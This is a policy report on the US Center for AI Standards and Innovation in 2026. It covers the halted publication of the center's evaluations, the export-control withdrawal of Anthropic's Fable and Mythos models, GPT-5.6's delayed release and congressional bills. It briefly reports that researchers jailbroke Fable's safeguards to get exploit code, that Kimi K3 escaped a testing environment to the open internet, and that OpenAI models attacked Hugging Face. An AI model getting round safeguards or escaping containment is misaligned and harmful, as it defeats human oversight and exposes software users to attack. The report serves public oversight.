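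An earlier case at the Commerce Department shows what good evidence looks like. In September 2019 Trump wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian was likely to hit Alabama, and the local weather office corrected him. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which is part of the department, as NIST is, then issued an unsigned statement disowning the correction. The department's inspector general later traced the statement to senior Commerce officials acting on a White House request. Investigators could establish this because they had access to messages and witnesses, and because the agency had already contradicted itself in public.

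The best evidence of political interference at the center would be two versions of a report, from before and after a political official reviewed it, in which the conclusion changed without any new data. A written instruction to drop a result, or testimony from the staff who ran the test, would be nearly as good. Journalists might have trouble getting such documents because agencies can usually withhold drafts and internal advice from public records requests. Congress and the inspector general have a better chance of getting them.

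Outsiders could also compare results. If UK AISI or a developer reported a serious flaw in a model it had tested jointly with the center, and the center's report omitted the flaw, the center would have to explain why. A pattern would be more convincing than one such case, for example if the center regularly published good results for American models within weeks and never published bad ones.

By these standards, the public evidence is mixed. No one is known to have altered any of the center's results. But critics also feared that findings could be muted, and if the Journal's sources were right, the June directive did roughly that. Nobody has shown, however, that officials were trying to protect the industry.

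The AI Action Plan told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cites reports that the center has left such findings out of its latest evaluations. That would be odd, because the administration used the same kind of results against DeepSeek in 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether the staff decided that hacking was more urgent, especially for the hurried report on Kimi K3, or whether someone told them to leave politics out.

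Khanna's letter is evidence to treat with some caution. Khanna asks why the White House "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall, but writes on the first page that Fall resigned, as the Commerce Department also said. His account of the blocked reports relies on the Journal and Transformer, so it adds no new source. The letter is useful mainly because Khanna addressed the questions to an official who must know at least some of the answers.

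## How much the center's findings count in decisions

No AI company or other agency has to act on the center's findings, so their influence depends on whether the people in charge ask for them and take them seriously. The best-documented case is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and let them return less than three weeks later. The center seems to have had little influence on the withdrawal but more on what Anthropic had to fix before the models came back.

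### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive security work.

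Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem on Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

The next day, at Trump's direction, Lutnick told Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei that a letter was coming. After receiving it, Amodei realized he would have to take the models offline and called back. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., according to Fortune (2026).

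Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. He required a license before any foreign national could use the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't immediately check its users' nationalities, so it blocked everyone's access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called applying export controls to AI models and to access to them an "unprecedented step".

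The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners from everywhere. It is also unclear whether a company exports a model by answering a foreigner's question, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. At least one company sued over the order on 23 June.

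BIS didn't need a test result to send the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that such letters don't require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 17 July 2026). No rule required Lutnick to wait for a finding from the center either, although it is part of his department.

### The center's part in the withdrawal

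Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence on what happened. It reported that the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline and that someone had briefed Fall on the model's technical capabilities, but it gave no exact date for either. The models had been out for only three days, so the center may have tested them before the launch.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, but didn't name the agency. It said none of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. Anthropic also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. If the center took part in those tests, its work didn't lead anyone to stop the launch. A private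 company raised the alarm two days later.

The speed of the decision also supports Transformer's view. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on the day after Jassy's call. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the problem was clear, but it had little more than a day to run any of them before the letter. Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials who weighed in on the government's response, none of whom worked at the center: Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and three White House aides.

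Officials complained to reporters mostly about Anthropic's attitude. According to one source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem. The White House was already suspicious. A couple of weeks earlier, it had threatened Anthropic with export controls because an overseas organization with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. A source close to the company said Anthropic had ended that access without needing the threat.

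The two sides also disagreed about the technical facts. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said the technique allowed only routine defensive work. In its own tests, weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside security experts made a similar point in an open letter.

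The center had apparently tested the model and could have helped the public judge this dispute, but officials had reportedly just told it to stop publishing such results.

Kessler's testimony is the main evidence on the other side. He said Commerce had based the order on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When a committee member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the center's function. But Kessler was defending the decision to skeptical lawmakers, and S&P Global doesn't report him saying what the center had found or that it had recommended the order. The center may have supplied an assessment that officials used to justify an order they already wanted.

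### How the models came back

The center's influence is clearer in the negotiations that followed. Fall met with Anthropic and administration officials for technical talks the following Monday, apparently 15 June, according to Transformer. Anthropic's engineers were due at the Commerce Department that day. Cairncross, the NSA, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, also joined the talks, according to Axios.

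Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem and was only refining its changes. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the center and the NSA told the company that the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made further fixes. If this is right, Transformer's conclusion is too sweeping, because the center's judgment helped change the safeguards on a widely used product and may have kept it offline for longer.

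This account comes from a single anonymous official, who didn't distinguish the center's objections from the NSA's. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that the center judged even the old safeguards favorably, since those safeguards had supposedly made the ban necessary. Perhaps the center considered them strong overall but still wanted Anthropic to close the gap Amazon had found. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

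Other officials decided when the models could return. Bessent and White House chief of staff Susan Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic, according to Transformer, and agency heads gradually approved the changes. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable remained restricted.

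The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could get the models, which Lutnick's letter called "diversion risks." The center can measure how well a model hacks and how well its safeguards hold, but it has no particular expertise in vetting customers. When Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, he cited BIS's evaluation of the same risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Kessler's testimony suggests that BIS may have relied on the center's tests for part of that evaluation. Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July.

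### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process, but before its release. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month when two White House offices, Cairncross's and the science office, asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

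On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had to approve each partner, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who they were. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, whereas Anthropic had received an order. OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default."

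OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Reports differ on who, if anyone, cleared it. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* names the Commerce Department, while Holmberg's (2026) *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* names the White House, and both rely on Axios. A White House official told Mitchell that the administration had given no approval because OpenAI didn't need any. The law didn't require approval, but OpenAI had good reason to wait for a signal because it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market.

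The center's role in this case is even less clear. Both reports of the clearance mention government testing but don't name the testers, though the center is the obvious unit in Commerce to do it. Transformer describes the center as only peripherally involved. Since then, the center doesn't seem to have had a documented influence on the release of any American model.

### Advice, conditions and vetoes

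A government tester can have three kinds of influence over an AI model's release. If it only gives advice, the developer and other officials can ignore it. If a test is a condition of release, the developer has to wait until the test is done or until the model passes. If the tester has a veto, it can block the release. The Food and Drug Administration has a veto over new drugs, which companies can't sell without its approval.

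Officially, the center only gives advice, since its agreements are voluntary and the testing section of Executive Order 14409 authorizes no mandatory licensing.

Anthropic's promises to the government after the June dispute didn't change this. The company offered earlier access to important models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with government evaluators, computing power for government tests and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. It didn't promise to hold back a model if the evaluators objected. The offer was to "designated government partners", so the administration could send the NSA instead of the center.

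A testing center can also lose access to a model, which leaves it with no findings to inform decisions about that model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI concerned British officials.

In June, however, the center's advice temporarily helped determine whether the restrictions on Anthropic would be lifted. Fortune (2026) reported that US officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. The center helped judge whether it had. This condition was binding only because of Lutnick's letter, without which Anthropic could have ignored the center's advice and left the safeguards unchanged. The agency heads could also have overruled the center, either by approving the models over its objections or by keeping them offline despite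 a favorable assessment.

The administration may impose such conditions again. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and another person called the result a "de-facto licensing regime." Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the voluntary procedure in the June order. Under this system, how much the center's findings matter could vary from a great deal to not at all, depending on which officials are in charge and whether they consult the center. Transformer wrote in July that the center would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards then under discussion, but the administration has not announced such a role.

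Members of Congress raised similar concerns about the process. On 18 June, they wrote to Lutnick that the order raised important questions for the wider AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

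Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts." Such a process might require officials to obtain a technical finding and explain any decision that went against it. The center's findings would then count in decisions even if the center had no power to veto a release.

### The September accord

The most recent attempt to influence developers relies on their own promises. Six leading AI developers signed the safety accord on 29 September after a White House summit, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Because the accord is voluntary, it binds them morally at most, and ABC News noted in November that it still had no announced monitor.

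The center would be a natural choice for the job because it already has testing agreements with the leading American developers, and its staff know how to check a company's claims about a model. But it would need more than it has now, starting with company promises specific enough to check. For example, an inspector can verify a promise to test a model for hacking abilities before releasing it, but can hardly verify a promise to act "responsibly".

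The center would also need to see the companies' records. Tests can show what a model does, but not whether its developer kept its agents isolated during training or reported an accident promptly. Finding that out can require extensive inside access. In 2026, METR's investigators had to work inside OpenAI to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, and even Anthropic missed a break-in when it first searched its own records. Public descriptions of the center's agreements mention access to models and joint research, but no general right to inspect a company's files.

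Such inspections would strain a unit of about 30 people. Assigning just two employees to each of the six developers would occupy 40% of the center's staff and leave them less time for testing.

The center would also need someone to report its findings to. If it found that a company had broken a promise but couldn't publish the finding, the company might face little more than private criticism. Export controls are a poor remedy for a broken promise that doesn't involve foreigners. The Federal Trade Commission might be more useful, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman belongs to the Super Intelligence Force. But a vague promise to the president would make a weak case.

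Finally, the center might lose some of the companies' trust. Developers now let its staff look for flaws partly because they expect help fixing them. They might share less with staff who could also report them for breaking the accord. The administration could reduce this problem by giving the inspections to a separate team or an outside auditor, but the companies would still have to give the inspectors access. Nothing public about the accord shows that they have agreed to do so.

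## Budget, legal standing and what Congress proposes

Congress gives the center $10 million a year but has never passed a law establishing it. A House committee unanimously approved a bill to do so in June 2026, and stronger proposals have followed, but none had become law by early December. Most of them would give the center more money and security but would have done much less to prevent the halt in publication.

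### What the center can spend

Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Taken literally, that is a maximum, so the Commerce Department could spend less. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* notes that the center received the same amount in each of the previous two fiscal years. Over that time, the models it tests became far more capable.

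The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for new technology. Transformer reports that the loan is split across two years, which gives the center about $15 million for 2026. Agencies normally have to repay at least part of such loans. Once the center has spent the loan, its annual budget will return to $10 million unless Congress raises the appropriation.

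The loan probably explains why two comparisons with UK AISI seem to disagree. The AP story that ABC News carried in November puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British one, based on the $10 million appropriation, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the center's funding, based on the $15 million total, which implies a little under $90 million. Both comparisons would be about right if the British budget were $85 million, which is 8.5 times the appropriation and 5.7 times the total. The AP's comparison is better for judging what Congress provides, and Transformer's for judging what the center can do this year.

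The center has about 30 employees. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more than three times as many. The funding gap is larger than the staffing gap, because the center has about $500,000 per employee this year and UK AISI has roughly $900,000. Some of the extra money probably goes to computing and outside researchers.

If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary and benefits, 30 employees cost roughly $7.5 million. That leaves the center about $7.5 million this year, or $2.5 million without the loan, for computing, secure facilities, contractors and any experiments with human volunteers. The smaller sum would cover model access for about six investigations like METR's at OpenAI, which used about $400,000 worth. American developers can reduce the center's costs by giving it free access to their models, but the center has to provide its own computers to run open Chinese models.

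Michael Kratsios, who would supervise the center's leaders if they moved to the White House, told a House committee in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted the center to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in government.

### What the lack of a statute allows

Because no statute defines the center's duties or its place in the government, the administration was able to rename it twice, rewrite its mission and stop its reports on models without asking Congress. It could also move the center to another part of the Commerce Department or close it. A later administration could reverse all these decisions just as easily.

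This flexibility has sometimes been useful. The Biden administration took only nine months to set up the institute and sign its first testing agreements. Congress has been much slower and still has not passed a law establishing the center. According to MeriTalk, a Senate committee approved by voice vote a bill to do so in 2024, and four senators from both parties introduced a new version, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 26 February 2026.

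When Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of its work. He said lawmakers now had to make sure it had "sufficient resources and authority", but the center's appropriation has not grown since.

### The questions Congress asked in August

The best-documented of the August inquiries about the missing reports is Representative Ro Khanna's letter to Lutnick. Besides asking for the reasons behind the directors' departures, the deleted web page and the blocked reports, Khanna asked three questions:

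- How would the department respond to the security weaknesses of Kimi K3, and how would it prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models?
- How would it measure the risks of open Chinese models while the center had no permanent director?
- Would the center test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

The blocked reports were only a small part of the letter. Khanna's main complaint was that the center no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda. The House Select Committee on the CCP's press release, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026), has the same emphasis. Khanna didn't ask for the center's results on American models. The question about Kimi K3 referred to reports that the model had escaped from an outside group's testing environment in August and reached the open internet.

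Lutnick doesn't seem to have answered publicly, and Khanna, as a member of the minority, could not issue a subpoena alone.

In a letter to the administration that Senator Warner's office (2026) released on 4 August, other senators objected to case-by-case restrictions on American models and asked for a clear public framework. CyberScoop quotes their warning that even justified interventions can do harm if decisions are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They also wanted the administration to keep Congress informed about its use of export controls. That would help lawmakers follow decisions like the withdrawal of Mythos and Fable, but it would not get the center to publish reports again.

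### What OpenAI wants

OpenAI asked for a stronger center on 2 June, a week before the halt became public. Its proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), calls for a permanent institution with "sufficient funding" but gives no amount. The director would report directly to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official, and the center would get faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computing.

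Once the center was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. The center could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the center's findings and explain how they had responded. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted a civilian center to lead the testing, while the White House had given that role to the NSA.

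OpenAI would benefit from much of this. It would face one set of national rules instead of several state ones, and a government test could reassure its customers without giving the government a veto. A center with 30 employees could easily miss the deadline when several companies released models in the same month, and those models would then be released before their evaluations were finished. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation, which would favor companies that can get one quickly.

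But the proposal would also impose duties on OpenAI, including mandatory tests, yearly outside audits and the publication of unfavorable findings. The company has also supported some state bills, rather than only using the promise of a federal law to oppose them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed four California bills in September, some of which the company had previously declined to support. He also urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned.

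The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a critical commentary on OpenAI's paper under the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The commentary contrasts OpenAI's proposal with a framework that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its evaluation. Under OpenAI's plan, a company could publish a damning evaluation and release the model anyway. Publicity might deter some companies, but probably not one that thought a competitor was about to overtake it.

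### The two main bills

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads both of the main House proposals. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) deals only with the center. The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covers much more, including worker training and fraud. The table compares what each proposal would do to the center.

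| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Inside NIST | Under the commerce secretary, outside NIST |
| Name | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Authorized money | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
| First director | Within three months of enactment | Within three months of the center's establishment |
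| The center's own evaluations | Director may publish them | No duty to publish them |
| Power over companies | None | Licenses their auditors and refers cases to the attorney general |
| State AI laws | Unchanged | Overrides some of them for three years |
| Expiry | After five years | After three years |

The money in both bills is only an authorization. Congress would still have to appropriate it each year and could provide less.

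The **AI Security and Innovation Act** would mostly write the center's present work into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that went to the committee, would have the center make voluntary testing agreements, evaluate American and foreign models, and support voluntary standards, but would give it no regulatory power. The center could hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's official rate, a little under $300,000.

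The bill would also give the director a seat in any interagency White House process on AI policy. Such a seat could have mattered when the administration was planning the classified tests. Within 180 days, the center would have to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, whereas the threshold in Executive Order 14409 is secret.

A confidentiality clause could make publication harder. Any information a company gives the center would be exempt from public records requests, and the center could release it only with the company's consent. The center's own test results may not count as company information, but a developer unhappy with a report could argue that it reveals such information. The draft Great American AI Act contains nearly the same clause.

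Obernolte considers $20 million too little. At the committee meeting on 25 June, he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on expert hires. Transformer's sources attributed the smaller sum to House rules, which they said kept the bill within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee and stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call's account of the meeting suggests that Obernolte did offer his, though the ceiling may be why he withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more money but didn't want to endanger the bill.

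$20 million would be only a third more than the $15 million the center has this year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with that money the center could do much the same work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

The committee's text of the bill also says the commerce secretary "may" study whether to move the center out of NIST and either put it in another Commerce agency or make it an agency of its own. Transformer wrote that the bill "calls for" this study, but the text makes it optional. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense departments instead, because Commerce's job of promoting businesses could conflict with testing their products. The study would not cover those departments.

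The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would make the center more like a regulator. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would also have to hire a licensed private auditor. The auditor would check whether the company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough, then send the results to the center.

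The center would license the auditors, set rules on their conflicts of interest, and suspend or expel those that broke the rules. If an audit uncovered a violation, the center could refer the case to the attorney general. A developer that violated the transparency rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of violation. But Transformer notes that companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

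The center could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, and spend the money without waiting for a new appropriation. This would protect it from budget cuts but make it partly dependent on the companies whose models it tests. The draft limits the fees to the center's costs.

In exchange, Congress would override some state laws on AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would still make companies publish much of what California already requires, and state attorneys general could help enforce it.

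### Whether the proposals would have prevented the events of 2026

The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". If the bill had been law in June, it would have made the halt in publication slightly harder to impose, because Chris Fall could have argued that the decision to publish was his and not the White House's. But the commerce secretary could have dismissed him for insisting on this, and he would have broken no law by agreeing to stop.

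The Great American AI Act would require the center to publish regular summaries of what auditors found, with redactions for security and trade secrets. The summaries would combine results from several companies and wouldn't replace the center's comparisons of named models.

OpenAI's plan would have protected publication best, because it would have required developers to release the center's findings themselves, and an order to the center would not have stopped them. But each developer would have written its own account of the findings, and reports on Chinese models would still have depended on the center.

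The simplest protection is a duty to publish, but none of the proposals includes one, and the letter that Senator Budd's office (2026) released in June contains no request for one. Congress could require the center to release an unclassified summary of each evaluation within a fixed period or tell its oversight committees why it had not.

Both bills set a deadline for appointing a director, but it seems to apply only to the first director. Lutnick could have met it by appointing Burns, and nothing would have required a quick replacement for Fall. Neither bill gives the director a fixed term or protection from dismissal, so the White House could still have had Burns removed. Higher pay and a secure legal basis might have attracted more candidates, and OpenAI's hiring proposals would have helped in the same way.

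Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the administration could not legally move the whole center out of NIST, but it could probably still borrow three senior officials or ask the staff for informal reports. The bill would also let the director send assessments directly to the White House, both to Kratsios's office and to the National Security Council. The Great American AI Act has the same provision and, like OpenAI's plan, would remove the layer of NIST management between the center and the commerce secretary.

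These proposals would protect the center's existence much better than its independence. They would also fix its name in law, at least until they expired, because Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" doesn't change statutes.

### Objections to a larger or permanent center

Kratsios supports more resources but has argued for a narrow mission. According to MeriTalk, he said the center should focus on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards. By that reasoning, the center should not become an AI regulator, and the NSA or the Energy Department could do more of the sensitive testing. This argument has some merit, since a measurement agency has little experience policing companies. But the center is already one of the few places in government with people who know how to test frontier models, and standards are likely to be worse if the people writing them never run the tests.

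Growing too fast could also cause trouble. A tenfold increase in appropriations would require the center to hire many specialists in a field where it already struggles to recruit. OpenAI itself recommends adding duties gradually, together with the staff and money to carry them out. This is a better argument for increasing the budget in steps than for keeping it at $10 million.

Codifying the center could also make mistakes harder to correct. If Commerce is the wrong department for a safety tester, a statute that puts the center there would make it harder to move later. Both bills reduce this risk because their provisions would expire after a few years, but the center could then lose its legal basis just as it became established.

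Some critics want to go much further. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A better-funded center that can only advise developers would not address the concerns of critics who think developers should stop.

### Prospects after the midterms

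The AI Security and Innovation Act has no recorded action after the committee vote in June. Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the Great American AI Act as a whole. Transformer wrote that the bill's broad override of state laws had "all but killed" its chances in this Congress, so they tried to pass parts of it separately.

The main part became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four other representatives on 23 July, according to Representative Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). BillTrack50 says the bill would require licensed auditors for the largest developers and override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would have given Lutnick a clearer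 legal basis for acting against a dangerous model than the export controls he used in June, but it would belong to him, not the center. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), ARI welcomed the bill as an improvement on the draft but asked for major changes. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

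In September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

They will then face a different Congress, with Democrats controlling both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. For the center, oversight may change first. A committee majority can issue subpoenas and call officials to testify, so Democrats could ask Khanna's unanswered questions again, this time backed by subpoena power. They could also try to attach a publication requirement to the law that funds the center, without waiting for either of Obernolte's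 bills.

A new version of the AI Security and Innovation Act probably has the best chance of becoming law. Members of both parties voted for it, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Trump could veto the bill, but it would give the center no power over companies, so it fits fairly well with the administration's preference for cooperating with the industry over regulating it. Vice President Vance praised that approach in September, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's chances are harder to predict because many Democrats object to overriding state laws, the part of the bill that developers such as OpenAI most want.

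In July, Bullock told Transformer that perhaps nothing would happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens" and lawmakers suddenly took an interest in the center. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Obernolte told Kratsios that the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission".
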